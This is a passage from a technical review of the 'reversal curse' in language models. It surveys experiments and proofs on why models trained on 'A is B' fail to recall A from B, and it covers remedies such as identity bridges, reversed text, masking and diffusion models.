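Other tests from the period had similar results. *Anchor function* (2024) reports that GPT-4 could recite the next line for 19 of 20 poems but the previous line for only one. *Beyond Memorization* (2024) describes a similar experiment with memorized passages, in which models always found the next sentence easily but had much more trouble with the previous one, even though both were adjacent to the sentence in the question.

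People also find it hard to recall things backwards. Berglund and colleagues mention that we are slower to recite the alphabet backwards, and psychologists have found the same for other sequences. To allow for this, Allen-Zhu and Li added a test that they considered easy for people. They hid one character in each of 2,244 common four-character Chinese idioms and asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to supply it. They estimate that an average Chinese person with a middle-school education would get the first character right over 80% of the time, given the other three, but the models had great difficulty working backwards.

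Allen-Zhu and Li treat all these GPT-4 results as illustrations because they could not see its training data. Their main evidence comes from models they trained on synthetic biographies. But the 65.9% does show that GPT-4 had encoded much of the novel. When asked for the preceding sentence, it presumably failed mostly on sentences it could recite when given the one before them.

### Getting there by another route

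The Bible was an exception. Allen-Zhu and Li found that GPT-4 could often give the verse before a given verse by writing out steps. It first wrote the number of the verse in the question, such as 9:5, then subtracted one to get 9:4 and recited that verse.

This works because, in the many Bible texts and quotations online, the verse number appears sometimes before the verse and sometimes after it, so a model can learn to recall either from the other. Every step except the subtraction is a forward recall. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that GPT-4 was not searching backwards.

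The detour is good evidence for the recall explanation. GPT-4 could work out which verse "the preceding verse" referred to, and it had the text in its weights. It needed a cue in its context to recall that text, and the verse number provided one. The sentences of *Pride and Prejudice* aren't numbered, so GPT-4 could not use the same method there. However, Allen-Zhu and Li give no success rate for the Bible task, and a written chain of thought does not prove that the model depended on it. Asking for the verse while forbidding any written working would test this, since accuracy should fall sharply if the number was essential.

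In *RECALL*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2025) asked several models which line of the US national anthem comes before "O say does that star-spangled banner yet wave". GPT-4 repeatedly gave a wrong line from earlier in the anthem. Llama-3-405B, Google's Gemini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also failed, even when told to reason step by step or work by elimination.

Nwadike and colleagues then split the task into two steps. They first asked the model to write out the lines surrounding the one in question, then told it to find the answer among them. GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B succeeded on every text in a collection of nursery rhymes, poems and speeches. People do much the same when they recite a song from the beginning to recall what comes before a certain line.

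Nwadike and colleagues propose that repeated phrases lead the model back to the beginning. For instance, the title of the anthem appears 73 times in its Wikipedia article, so a model can go from a late line to the title and from there to an earlier line. They tested the idea by training a very small model on sequences such as 79, 155, 264, 79. Given 264, the model could produce 79 and then 155, the number before 264. It is less certain whether large models do this with the anthem, because nobody has traced a particular answer to a particular repeated phrase.

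Ordinary step-by-step prompts failed. More reasoning did not help until the prompt got the model to recite the relevant text, and after that the reasoning was trivial. A chain of thought helps with a reverse question when it includes a forward route to the answer, but some facts offer no such route. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) returns to the invented celebrities, whose facts have no verse numbers or titles to connect them. Training a model to think before answering produced some correct reversals, but putting the facts in the prompt still worked best. One difficulty is that models are unreliable at checking their own facts.

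### Newer models

The GPT-4 scores come from a 2023 model and the anthem scores from 2023 and 2024 models, so they are poor guides to how often a current model fails. The gap has not disappeared, though. Calderon and colleagues found in 2026 that newer models also did worse on reverse questions about facts from Wikipedia.

Books for testing newer models need to be chosen carefully, because a model may not know even a famous text well enough to continue it. Allen-Zhu and Li tried Shakespeare's sonnets in 2023 but gave up on comparing the two directions because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could barely continue the poems forwards. *GhazalBench* (Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) shows that newer models can still have this problem. Models were given the first verse of a couplet by one of two classical Persian poets, Hafez or Saadi, and asked for the second, with web search turned off. GPT-5.2 completed 44.5%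 of the Hafez couplets but only 2.6% of the Saadi couplets, although both poets are famous. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had little success even with Hafez.

Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh tested only the forward direction, but their results affect how the reverse direction should be tested. GPT-5.2 can rarely give the second verse of a Saadi couplet from the first, so a failure to give the first from the second would be almost no evidence of the reversal curse. With Hafez, a fair test would use only the couplets that GPT-5.2 had completed, and would have to allow for the same selection effect as in the celebrity experiment.

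## Why training on one direction leaves the other unlearned

The likelihood test suggests that training on "A is B" leaves no usable link from B to A in the weights. Berglund and colleagues mostly left the explanation to later work, but they sketched one. An update on "A is B" may slightly change the model's representation of A to include information about B. It would make sense for the same update to add information about A to the representation of B, but the update is "myopic", in that it depends on the probability the model gave to B after reading A and not on whether the model will later have to produce A from B.

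They cite earlier research that fits this sketch. Researchers who edited a fact in a model's weights found that the change did not carry over to the reverse direction. Others have described stored facts as directed key-value pairs, which work rather like dictionary entries, where the headword leads to the definition but not the reverse.

### What one training step changes

A model gives every token in its vocabulary a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose it is training on "Alice's husband is Bob" and has read everything before "Bob". The loss at that point is $-\log p_{\text{Bob}}$, and a step of gradient descent pushes the scores in proportion to

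$$\text{Bob: } +(1 - p_{\text{Bob}}), \qquad \text{any other token } v\text{: } -p_v.$$

Bob's score rises and every other score falls a little. The training program does this by adjusting the weights that produced the scores, which are those that respond to the words already read, such as "Alice" and "husband". The answer to "Who is Bob's wife?" depends on how the model responds to "Bob" as an input, and "Bob" was not an input here. In a large model many weights serve several purposes, so the step will also affect answers to other questions, but nothing directs those effects towards the answer "Alice".

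Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, turned this idea into a theorem. (Theirs is a separate paper from the 2026 study of invented families.) Their simplified one-layer transformer reads an entity and a relation, then predicts a second entity. Its weights reduce to a table $Y$, in which $Y_{A,B}$ is the score that A as an input gives to B as the next token. The probability of B is then

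$$P(B \mid A, \text{relation}) = \frac{\exp(Y_{A,B})}{\sum_v \exp(Y_{A,v})}.$$

Training on the forward fact raises $Y_{A,B}$ and slightly lowers the other entries in A's row. The reverse question uses B's row, whose entries all stay at their initial value of zero, so every token gets the same score. By the theorem, the forward probability approaches 1 while the reverse probability never exceeds $1/M$, where $M$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Zhu and colleagues call this effect "weight asymmetry".

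The proof assumes single-token entities, a large vocabulary and a learning rate within a certain range. The training data also contains other pairs in both orders, but these do not help the model reverse the pairs it saw in only one order. This result is less informative than it looks, because the formula above does not include the relation. A model that predicts from the entity alone cannot learn that "husband" and "wife" are inverses, however many couples it trains on.

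A second proof in the same paper covers a model that has already had some training, as long as it starts out close to guessing on the new facts. For any small number $\epsilon$, if the model's vectors are long enough, then with high probability

$$\frac{L_{\text{reverse}}(t)}{L_{\text{reverse}}(0)} \ge \left(\frac{L_{\text{training}}(t)}{L_{\text{training}}(0)}\right)^{\epsilon}$$

at every time $t$. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, for instance, training could cut the loss on the training facts to a millionth of its initial value and the reverse loss would still be at least 87% of what it was.

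Zhu and colleagues also trained a 24-layer model on 140 pairs in both orders and 60 pairs in one order only. It learned the training sentences almost perfectly, but averaged over ten runs, it did no better than a uniform guess on the missing direction of the 60 pairs. When they fed the model single tokens, the scores were high for the links it had trained on and near zero for the missing ones.

The asymmetry depends on the training loss. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) prove that training on "A is B" strengthens the link from B to A in a one-layer model that learns by filling in hidden words, since the hidden word is sometimes A. Zhu and colleagues point out that a loss that strengthens both directions at once might also teach a model to write "tall is John" after training on "John is tall".

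### Two couples in a one-layer model

*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a one-layer model that does use the relation. The model is small enough to work through with two couples, using "Alice's husband is Bob" and "Carol's husband is Dave" as the training data.

For an entity $s$ and a relation $r$, the model's scores (or logits) are

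$$\text{scores}(s, r) = \tfrac{1}{2} W z_s + \tfrac{1}{2} W z_r.$$

Here $z_s$ and $z_r$ are the vectors that stand for the entity and the relation, and $W$ is the product of two matrices that transformers learn, the output matrix and the value matrix. Each name's vector is a single 1 among zeros, so multiplying it by $W$ just picks out that name's column. The vector for "wife" is minus the vector for "husband". Call the women A and the men B. Leaving aside the column for "husband", $W$ has four blocks:

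$$W = \begin{pmatrix} A \to A & B \to A \\ A \to B & B \to B \end{pmatrix}$$

The lower-left block holds the forward facts, from each woman to her husband. The reverse question needs the upper-right block.

Many different matrices would fit the two training sentences. To find out which one training settles on, Ma and colleagues use a result from Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*. Gradient descent with small steps tends towards the matrix that separates right answers from wrong ones by a fixed margin and has the smallest nuclear norm. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, and it is small when a few simple patterns account for all the entries. For two couples, the solution in Ma and colleagues' proof works out as follows, up to an overall scale:

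| Output | Input: Alice | Input: Carol | Input: Bob | Input: Dave | Input: "husband" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | −1/12 | −1/12 | 0 | 0 | −1/6 |
| Carol | −1/12 | −1/12 | 0 | 0 | −1/6 |
| Bob | 7/12 | −5/12 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Dave | −5/12 | 7/12 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |

The query for Alice's husband is half of Alice's column plus half of the "husband" column. Bob scores 3/8 and the other three names each score −1/8, so the model correctly answers Bob.

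The scores for Bob's wife are half of Bob's column, which is all zeros, minus half of the "husband" column. Alice and Carol both score 1/12, and Bob and Dave both score −1/12. The scores therefore separate the women from the men but don't distinguish Alice from Carol.

The tie shows that this model has no dormant link for the reverse question to activate. A link would require Bob's column to distinguish Alice from Carol, and it doesn't.

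The model prefers women because of the assumption that "wife" is the exact opposite of "husband". If the relation were "spouse", with one vector for both directions, the same weights would give the two men 1/12 and the two women −1/12. Asked for Bob's spouse, the model would name a man, because only men were answers in training. Gemini similarly kept producing names that had been answers in its fine-tuning data.

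Ma and colleagues prove that, with two or more couples, forward training alone leaves the right woman with exactly the same score as every other woman. Besides the single-token names and the opposite vectors, their theorem assumes that the model gives equal weight to the entity and the relation, and that the smallest-norm solution is unique. It describes where the weights end up after long training with small steps. When the researchers trained a one-layer model on ten pairs, its weights matched the prediction and the right reverse answer's rank stayed near its starting level.

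### The identity bridge

As a remedy, Ma and colleagues propose adding sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob". They call this an identity bridge. Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) introduced the device in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* for questions that join two facts. The sentences contain no information about who is married to whom, so it is surprising that they help.

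A single couple is enough to show why they do. Ignore the relation, set each entry that training must make large to 1, and let $x$ be the entry from Bob to Alice. The two cases are

$$\text{forward only: } \begin{pmatrix} 0 & x \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{with the bridge: } \begin{pmatrix} 1 & x \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

For a two-by-two matrix, the square of the nuclear norm is the sum of the squared entries plus twice the absolute value of the determinant. In the forward-only case, this is $(1 + |x|)^2$, which is smallest at $x = 0$, so training leaves the reverse entry at zero. With the bridge, it is $(x-1)^2 + 4$ for $x$ up to 1 and greater than 4 for larger $x$, so the minimum is at $x = 1$. Filling in the missing entry with 1 makes the two rows identical, so the matrix has rank one.

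More couples add more constraints, and the entry from Bob to Alice need not reach 1. Ma and colleagues prove that this entry is larger than the entry from Bob to any other woman, and that Alice gets the highest score overall. In their ten-pair experiment, the one-layer model with the bridge got every reversal right.

This argument holds only if the output and value matrices are separate, as they are in real transformers. Huang and colleagues found that a one-layer model with separate matrices could draw a related kind of inference, but a model that combined them could not. In the example above, training a single combined matrix favours a small sum of squares, $3 + x^2$, which is smallest at $x = 0$ even with the bridge. The 2024 proof by Zhu and colleagues uses a combined matrix, so a bridge would probably not help its model either.

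### The wording that worked

Ma and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has about a billion weights, on 100 fictional couples made by pairing real first names at random. Trained on forward facts alone, the model answered almost none of the reverse questions correctly. With the bridge added, it answered nearly 50% correctly, and it did about as well on parent-child pairs.

However, the version of the bridge in the theorem, "The name of Alice is Alice", never produced a reversal in this model. The successful training set had three kinds of sentence:

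- "The name of Alice's husband is Bob", repeated six times.
- "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice."
- "The name of Bob is Bob."

The test question was "The wife of Bob is?" The second sentence nearly states the answer. Since the first sentence identifies Alice's husband as Bob, replacing "Alice's husband" with "Bob" gives "The wife of Bob is Alice". The second sentence is true of any married woman, whoever her husband is, so it does not add the missing fact. But it makes "Alice" the prediction target after "the wife of" and a description of Bob.

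The model can therefore succeed by learning that anything named Bob has the wife Alice. The training data gives "Alice's husband" both properties but gives "Bob" only the name. Huang and colleagues studied this kind of generalization. Their models learned that some people who live in Paris speak French, and extended this to other residents of Paris. The models also extended links that the researchers had made up, such as one between where people live and which programming language they use, so this ability can produce false beliefs.

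In the one-layer model, the two versions of the bridge are equivalent because the vectors for "wife" and "husband" cancel, leaving only Alice. They are not equivalent in Llama, where training on the plain version taught the model to copy the name in the question about 60% of the time, as in "The wife of Bob is Bob". The theorem therefore covers a wording that fails in Llama. The wording that succeeds in the experiment matches the theorem only if real models also treat relations as vectors that cancel.

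The 50% also depends on other details. Repeating the forward facts helped a lot, as did weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step and pushes them towards a small nuclear norm. Accuracy was 12% with a weight decay of 0.15, 55% with 0.30 and 33% with 0.45. Names mattered even more. The model got nearly all the reversals right when one-token numbers such as "34" replaced the names, but about 10% with three-token names such as "Catalina".

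Both versions of the bridge make Alice a prediction target. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno and colleagues found that models need this kind of training signal to reverse a fact. But the plain bridge fails, which shows that the signal isn't enough on its own. Alice also has to be the target in a context that the model can connect with Bob.

### One person, two representations

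Wang and Sun suggest that the cause lies in how transformers represent people and things. When a model reads "Bob", its lower layers combine the tokens of the name into an internal vector for Bob. When it is about to answer "Bob", its upper layers hold another vector that makes the name a likely output. Nothing in ordinary training requires the model to treat the two vectors as representing the same person. If it doesn't, it learns from "Alice's husband is Bob" when to answer "Bob", but learns nothing it can use when Bob is the subject.

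Wang and Sun connect the reversal curse to the binding problem, a long-standing question in cognitive science about how brains or artificial networks combine scattered information into unified concepts. A person who reads about the host of the 2024 Summer Olympics and later about the centre of the French Revolution recognizes that both are Paris. Wang and Sun conjecture that transformers are bad at making this kind of connection, a problem they call inconsistency.

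They suspect a second problem, entanglement, which arises when different people have similar names. Let $a$ and $b$ be the vectors for two people, and let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ be the patterns of activity in the layer below that their names produce. A training step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the first vector by

$$\Delta a = -\eta \lVert\alpha\rVert^2 \frac{\partial L}{\partial a} - \eta\,(\alpha \cdot \beta) \frac{\partial L}{\partial b}.$$

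The first term is the intended update. The second is interference from what the model is learning about the other person, and it grows with the overlap between the patterns. Updates about two people called Smith would probably interfere in this way.

The experiments support both conjectures, at least for small models. Wang and Sun had found that transformers reverse facts well when each entity has one learned vector. They then gave every entity a two-token name, with ten entities sharing each token, as people share surnames. Accuracy on reversals fell to 0.0%, regardless of model depth.

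In the next experiment, instead of the next token, the model had to predict the internal vector that its own lower layers produce when they process the answer's name. A name such as Bob therefore has the same representation whether it is the answer or the subject. The model reversed many of the facts, but did worse with more layers or when more entities shared each token. With 20 entities per token, the deeper versions scored close to zero.

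Making the layers wider helped only a little. A memory layer that effectively gave each name its own vector helped much more, with almost the same number of weights, so a shortage of capacity does not explain the interference. Adding the memory layer to an ordinary next-token model did not help, which suggests that inconsistency is the main obstacle and that entanglement matters only after inconsistency is resolved.

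Wang and Sun caution that their design works because they knew where in the network to find each entity's vector, and because every name in their data belonged to exactly one entity. A memory layer that stored "Samuel Clemens" and "Mark Twain" separately would make learning harder.

Two-hop questions also provide evidence of a gap between input and output. Lin and colleagues took a model's internal state just before it output an entity and inserted that state where the model would normally read the entity. Without an identity bridge, the model could not go on to the next fact. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) suggests a similar cause for such failures. *Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that identity bridges align the vectors of linked entities.

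### Where the accounts disagree

These accounts all predict that a model trained on name-first facts about Daphne Barrington will fail to name her when given her film, but they differ on what would change that.

If weight asymmetry explains the reversal curse, training on other facts in both orders should not help. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a model may need to see token Y follow token X in the same sequence before it can predict Y from X. The successful bridge is a counterexample, since Alice never follows Bob in its training sentences. Wang and Sun's models with one vector per entity are another, since they reversed facts they had seen in only one order, even with only one layer.

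The two papers study different conditions, so both results can hold. The table $Y$ has a separate entry for every ordered pair, so training can change one entry without changing its reverse. In Wang and Sun's models, each score comes from vectors of 768 numbers, and at least 4,000 entities have to fit into that space, so the models can't adjust every pair independently. This probably helps them learn a general rule. They also had much more data to learn the rule from: at least 2,500 entities, compared with 140 pairs for the 24-layer model that failed. Training the 24-layer model on more and more pairs would show whether the amount of data accounts for the difference.

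The proofs treat every name as one token, so they cannot explain why Llama reversed facts about "34" but mostly failed with "Catalina". Under Wang and Sun's binding account, names that the model must assemble from more tokens should be harder to reverse. The Llama result fits that account, but longer names may also be harder for the model to produce exactly, and the experiment did not vary length and overlap separately.

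The accounts differ over why the link is missing from the weights. None of them depends on the model failing to understand that marriage works both ways, and all are compatible with the model reversing the fact correctly when it is in the prompt.

### How far one-layer proofs reach

The proofs show that next-token training can fit every forward fact perfectly without learning any of the reverse ones, and that this happens in very simple models. They do not show that deeper models must fail, and *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that they need not.

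Researchers trained 12-layer models from scratch on 1,000 invented families. For half the families, they left out every statement about who someone's father or mother was, but kept the statements about sons, daughters, spouses and siblings. All 27 models learned the training facts perfectly. Models trained with a weight decay below 1.0 did poorly on the omitted parent facts. At higher values, some models reached nearly perfect accuracy while others still failed, even though runs at the same setting differed only in their random seed.

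In a successful model, Kim and colleagues could describe each relation as a matrix $M$ that links the vectors of two people. Swapping the rows and columns of the matrix for "husband" gave a good matrix for "wife". These models stored each fact in a form that supports both directions, even though the training loss covered only one. The role of weight decay fits Ma and colleagues' argument that pressure towards simpler weights can fill in a missing link.

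Kim and colleagues' data made this easier than usual. Relatives shared surnames, and a model could often infer a missing father from two other facts, such as who his wife and son were. The data about invented celebrities lacks these clues. Nobody has shown that large pretrained models store ordinary facts in this form, and Kim and colleagues doubt that any one form would cover all of them.

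## Whether training in both directions stores one fact or two

Several methods that change which words a model has to predict in training raise its accuracy on reverse questions about the invented celebrities from zero to well over half, without adding any new information about the people. This should not happen if the failures came from faulty logic, so it supports the recall explanation. It doesn't show whether a model that passes the test has stored one fact about Daphne Barrington and her film that it can use in either direction, or has learned two facts separately.

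### Two ways to split a probability

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, start from a basic rule of probability. The chance of a text that consists of A and B splits into factors in two ways:

$$P(A, B) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A) = P(B)\,P(A \mid B).$$

Next-token training on "A is B" fits $P(A)$ and $P(B \mid A)$, but a reverse question needs $P(A \mid B)$. Since $P(A)P(B \mid A) = P(B)P(A \mid B)$, anyone who knew the whole distribution could work out either pair of factors. But a language model computes each factor anew from the text it is given, and the loss does not penalize errors in $P(A \mid B)$. The argument does not depend on what A and B mean, so it would apply equally to any two neighbouring words. Kitouni and colleagues therefore see the reversal curse as more than a failure to learn logical implications.

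One remedy is to hide a random share of the tokens in each training text, anywhere from almost none to all of them, and have the model predict the hidden ones from the rest. Masked language modelling, the method behind Google's 2018 model BERT, is similar but hides a fixed share, usually 15%. The difference matters for long names because, if each token has a 15% chance of being hidden, all three tokens of a name are hidden together only about once in 300 times. Otherwise, the visible tokens help the model guess the name. On a toy task that paired made-up names, next-token training scored 100% forwards and 0% in reverse, fixed-rate masking 21% and 22%, and random-rate masking 100% both ways.

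Kitouni and colleagues also built a more realistic test, WikiReversal, from Wikipedia passages. One passage says that the financier Agostino Magliani was a native of Laurino, so the forward question asks where he was born and the reverse question asks who was born in Laurino. The models trained on all the passages and 80% of the questions, then answered the rest:

| Model and training | Forward | Reverse |
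|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, next-token fine-tuning | 21% | 5.2% |
| Small model, next-token | 14% | 4.3% |
| Small model, fixed-rate masking | 3.4% | 2.7% |
| Small model, random-rate masking | 11% | 7.9% |

Mistral's score on reverse questions was about the same as when fine-tuning began, so it apparently learned little from the passages that it could use in reverse. Random-rate masking nearly doubled the small model's reverse score but lowered its forward accuracy somewhat, so it is far from a full solution. Some of these questions would be difficult for any model, though. For example, only one person in the dataset was born in Laurino, but many people outside it were, so asking who was born there has many correct answers.

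The gap between methods was much larger when the researchers split the forward and reverse questions into training and test sets separately, so that a model might train on one question about Magliani and be tested on the other. Random-rate masking then scored 66% forwards and 46% in reverse, compared with 28% and 6.2% for next-token training. Masking sometimes hides Magliani's name in the question about his birthplace and leaves "Laurino" visible, which gives the model practice at the reverse question.

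### Turning the text around

Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, kept next-token prediction and changed the text instead. Their models trained on every passage twice, once as written and once reversed. A shortened version of their example shows why the manner of reversal matters:

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | Cruise was born in Syracuse to Mary Lee Pfeiffer |
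| Word by word | Pfeiffer Lee Mary to Syracuse in born was Cruise |
| Names kept whole | Mary Lee Pfeiffer to Syracuse in born was Cruise |

The model still processes text from left to right, but in the reversed versions the mention of Pfeiffer comes before "Cruise", so the model can use it to predict "Cruise". Golovneva and colleagues compare the reversed text to a second language. The model can distinguish the two languages by their syntax, so training on reversed text doesn't make its ordinary prose worse.

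After ordinary fine-tuning on sentences that gave the invented celebrities' names first, Llama-2 7B scored 0% on questions that asked for the name. Adding reversed text with names kept whole raised the score to 89.7%. Cutting the text into random segments of up to 25 tokens and reversing the order of the segments raised it to 99.0%.

When the description came before the name in training and the question asked for the description, reversing the text while keeping names whole raised accuracy only from 4% to 6%, compared with 70% when random segments were kept whole. A description such as "the director of *A Journey Through Time*" is mostly not a name, so the method that protects names scrambles its word order. The model therefore had no practice writing the description in its normal order after the name.

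Golovneva and colleagues gave models all the details of an invented person's life and asked for the name. When the reversed training text kept names whole, the model produced the full name 99.0% of the time but the surname alone only 0.3% of the time. With word-by-word reversal, it produced the surname 99.3% of the time and the full name 0.0%. The first model had learned to write the surname only after the first name, and the second had learned to write the surname first. Each had learned to produce a particular string after particular text, so it's hard to describe either as having learned who the person is and being able to say so.

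Recall also depends on the text that precedes the name in training. Neither method produced the name from a birth date alone. In reversed biographies, the name comes after all the other details, and the model associates it with all of them together. Random-rate masking sometimes leaves only the date and the words around it visible, and Kitouni and colleagues used it to get 68% on the same kind of question.

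### Filling in blanks

Comparing results across papers is risky because the models differ as well as the training. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* avoids this problem by using one model, GLM, which supports both next-token training and filling in blanks. The researchers used each method to teach the 2-billion-weight version the same name-first facts about invented celebrities. Next-token training gave 69% on forward questions and 0% on reverse ones, while filling in blanks gave 72% and 88%. Since the model and the facts were the same, a missing grasp of identity cannot explain the 0% score.

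The researchers then adapted the idea to Llama-1, which normally predicts each token using only earlier ones. During their fine-tuning, the model predicts a hidden token using the tokens on both sides. At test time it generates text from left to right as usual. Reverse accuracy rose from 0% to 68.3% for the 7-billion-weight model and to 71.7% for the 13-billion-weight one. The method did not fix description-first facts. It made the right description more probable, but the model still rarely generated it correctly.

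They also tried the method on reversed maths problems, which state the final answer and ask for one of the original quantities. Llama-7B's score rose from 5.33% to 6.53%, which the researchers count as a real if small improvement in reasoning. But the premises of a maths problem are already in the prompt, so a method that repairs recall should help little. The much larger gain on the celebrities, nearly 70 points, is consistent with that. The comparison is loose, though, because Llama-7B, a small 2023 model, was poor at such problems to begin with.

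### Masked diffusion models

Masked diffusion models use random-rate masking as their main training method. They generate text by starting with a row of blanks and filling them in over several steps, in any order. Two examples are LLaDA, with 8 billion parameters, and Dream, with 7 billion.

Models trained to fill in hidden words suffer less from the reversal curse. The usual explanation is that training sometimes hides A in "A is B", so the model learns to predict A from B. Jeon and colleagues point out that this is incomplete, because the blank comes before B in the training example ("___ is B") but after B in the reverse question ("B is ___"). A full explanation also has to cover how learning to fill the first blank helps the model fill the second.

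In their one-layer model, B adds the following amount to the score for A:

$$\alpha \cdot w_{B \to A}.$$

The first factor, $\alpha$, is how strongly the blank attends to B, which depends on their positions. The second, $w_{B \to A}$, is a stored weight that does not depend on position. Training on "___ is B" raises this weight, which also helps the model complete "B is ___" if the blank still attends to B strongly enough.

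Jeon and colleagues tested this by changing only how the model encodes position. Many older models add a position signal to each token, which mixes position into the stored information. This method reached 11.5% reverse accuracy on sequences of ten tokens. Rotary encoding, now the most common method, leaves the stored information alone but changes the attention somewhat, and it reached 43.1%. A third method, which only adjusts attention according to distance, reached 99.8%. All three were almost perfect on forward questions. A one-layer autoregressive model scored zero on reverse questions.

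The two sentences share the link from B to A. The link from A to B is a different weight, as in Zhu and colleagues' one-layer model. So even in the account that comes closest to a shared store, two wordings that both start from B share a link, but the two directions do not.

Large diffusion models show a smaller gap between forward and reverse recall than autoregressive models do. After fine-tuning on parent-child facts in the forward direction only, LLaDA scored 76.7% on forward questions and 48.3% on reverse ones. Qwen-3.5 4B, an autoregressive model from 2026, scored 99.0% and 3.0%.

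These reverse scores depend a good deal on wording. In *DiffER*, He, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained LLaDA on statements such as "A's parent is B" and on questions in the same form. The model then scored 92.0% on "Who is A's parent?", 46.7% on "Who is B's child?" and 24.9% on "Whose parent is B?". It also scored only 24.5% on "Whose child is A?", even though that question has the same answer as the first and keeps the order of the training text. An unfamiliar wording can therefore lower scores as much as a reversal, and a test that changes both wording and direction cannot separate their effects.

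### Which words the model has to predict

All the successful methods make the source a prediction target at a point where the model can already see the target. Coda-Forno and colleagues tested whether this is the ingredient that matters. They compared three kinds of training:

- Next-token prediction, as in ordinary autoregressive models.
- Masked language modelling with BERT-Large, a model of 340 million weights.
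- Next-token prediction with masking added. The model reads a copy of the sentence with blanks in it, then has to produce the complete sentence. After reading "___ is B", it must write "A is B", so it predicts A with B already in view. For this they used Gemma-3 4B, which is a decoder, meaning that it looks only at earlier tokens.

They used four benchmarks: the invented celebrities, and Lampinen and colleagues' simple relations, nonsense comparisons and category hierarchy. For the simple relations they trained small models from scratch. Most of the training facts, or in some benchmarks about half, appeared in both directions, and the test used facts that had appeared in only one. Ordinary next-token training scored near zero throughout, while both kinds of masking did better on all four. The table gives reverse accuracy on the three benchmarks where the researchers could also run a version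 that never hid the source:

| Benchmark | Masked language modelling | Decoder with masking | Source never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple relations | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense comparisons | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The last column shows the main result. The model still saw A and B together in every example, and had to predict B and the words for the relation. BERT could also see the text on both sides of a blank. None of this helped unless the model sometimes had to predict A.

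In a mirror-image experiment, Coda-Forno and colleagues trained a masked model on "A > B", hiding A and the relation but never B, then asked it the forward question. It scored 0%, although B was visible in every training example and the question followed the training order. Reading a name evidently does not teach a model to produce it. The researchers suggest that this matters for fine-tuning on questions and answers, where developers often compute the loss on the answers alone. The model might then struggle to recall names that appear only in the questions, though the researchers did not test this.

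BERT and Gemma differ in size, design and earlier training, so the gap between 86.4% and 45.0% does not show that masked language modelling is the better method. BERT's score is also surprisingly high, given that Kitouni and colleagues got poor results with fixed-rate masking and Allen-Zhu and Li found that BERT-style models often fail to extract facts. BERT's earlier training may have helped, since Kitouni and colleagues trained their masked models from scratch, but nobody has run the comparison that would settle this.

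A model could pass these tests by learning only that A and B go together and naming whichever one is missing. Coda-Forno and colleagues ruled this out on two of the benchmarks. After training on "femp are more dangerous than glon", they gave the models the prompt "glon are more dangerous than", and the models never answered "femp". The models had learned something about the relation as well as the pair, and they answered correctly in a wording they had not seen for that fact. The researchers concede that masked language modelling, judged by its behaviour, could count as real generalization.

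### Signs of separate entries

To find out how the models did this, Coda-Forno and colleagues looked at their internal activity. They recorded the state of the feed-forward layers, which many researchers think work like a memory of keys and values, at the point where the model was about to answer. They then measured the cosine distance between pairs of states $u$ and $v$:

$$d(u, v) = 1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}.$$

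The distance is 0 when the two states point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. If the model stored one fact and used it for both questions, the states for "A > ___" and "B < ___" should be closer to each other than to the states for unrelated facts. In both kinds of model, these two states were far apart. In BERT-style models, the distance between a fact and its reverse was much like the distance between unrelated facts.

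Two states can be far apart and still be related in a regular way. The standard example is word vectors, where the step from "man" to "king" is roughly the same as the step from "woman" to "queen". A model might similarly have a standard step from any fact to its reverse. The researchers subtracted the state for each reverse question from the state for its forward question. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell these differences from the differences between two separate facts.

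The probe did no better than chance with the decoder when the separate facts were unrelated or shared only a relation. With masked language modelling, it mostly failed when the two facts shared a source. It found no distinctive reversal step in either case. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models probably store the two directions as separate entries, each with its own cue.

This evidence is only suggestive. The models are small, and the distances are averages over only 20 facts. The recorded states also come from just before the answer, when the model is about to write B in one case and A in the other, so they would differ somewhat even if the model stored the fact once and could recall it in both directions. Comparing them with states for other facts about the same source helps, since those facts have different answers too, but it does not remove the problem.

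A linear probe can also miss an existing connection. The relation matrices that Kim and colleagues found serve both directions, but one direction can't be converted to the other by adding the same offset every time, so this probe might well overlook such a structure. Kitouni and colleagues saw hints of regular structure in their toy model, where random-rate masking arranged the entities in a pattern that seemed to extend to facts seen in only one direction, but they judged this by eye from a two-dimensional plot.

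The finer details are even less certain. The distances suggest that the decoder groups facts by source more strongly than BERT does, while the probe suggests that BERT groups them more strongly. Both measures suggest that neither model treats a fact and its reverse as a special pair, and only that finding deserves much weight.

### Changing one direction and checking the other

A more direct test is to change the fact in one direction and see whether the other changes with it. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, did this with LLaDA and Dream, which are much larger than BERT. They used knowledge editing, which alters a few of a model's weights directly so that it gives a new answer to a question. Then they asked the reverse question about the new fact:

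| Edit | LLaDA-8B, reverse | Dream-7B, reverse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 20.3% |
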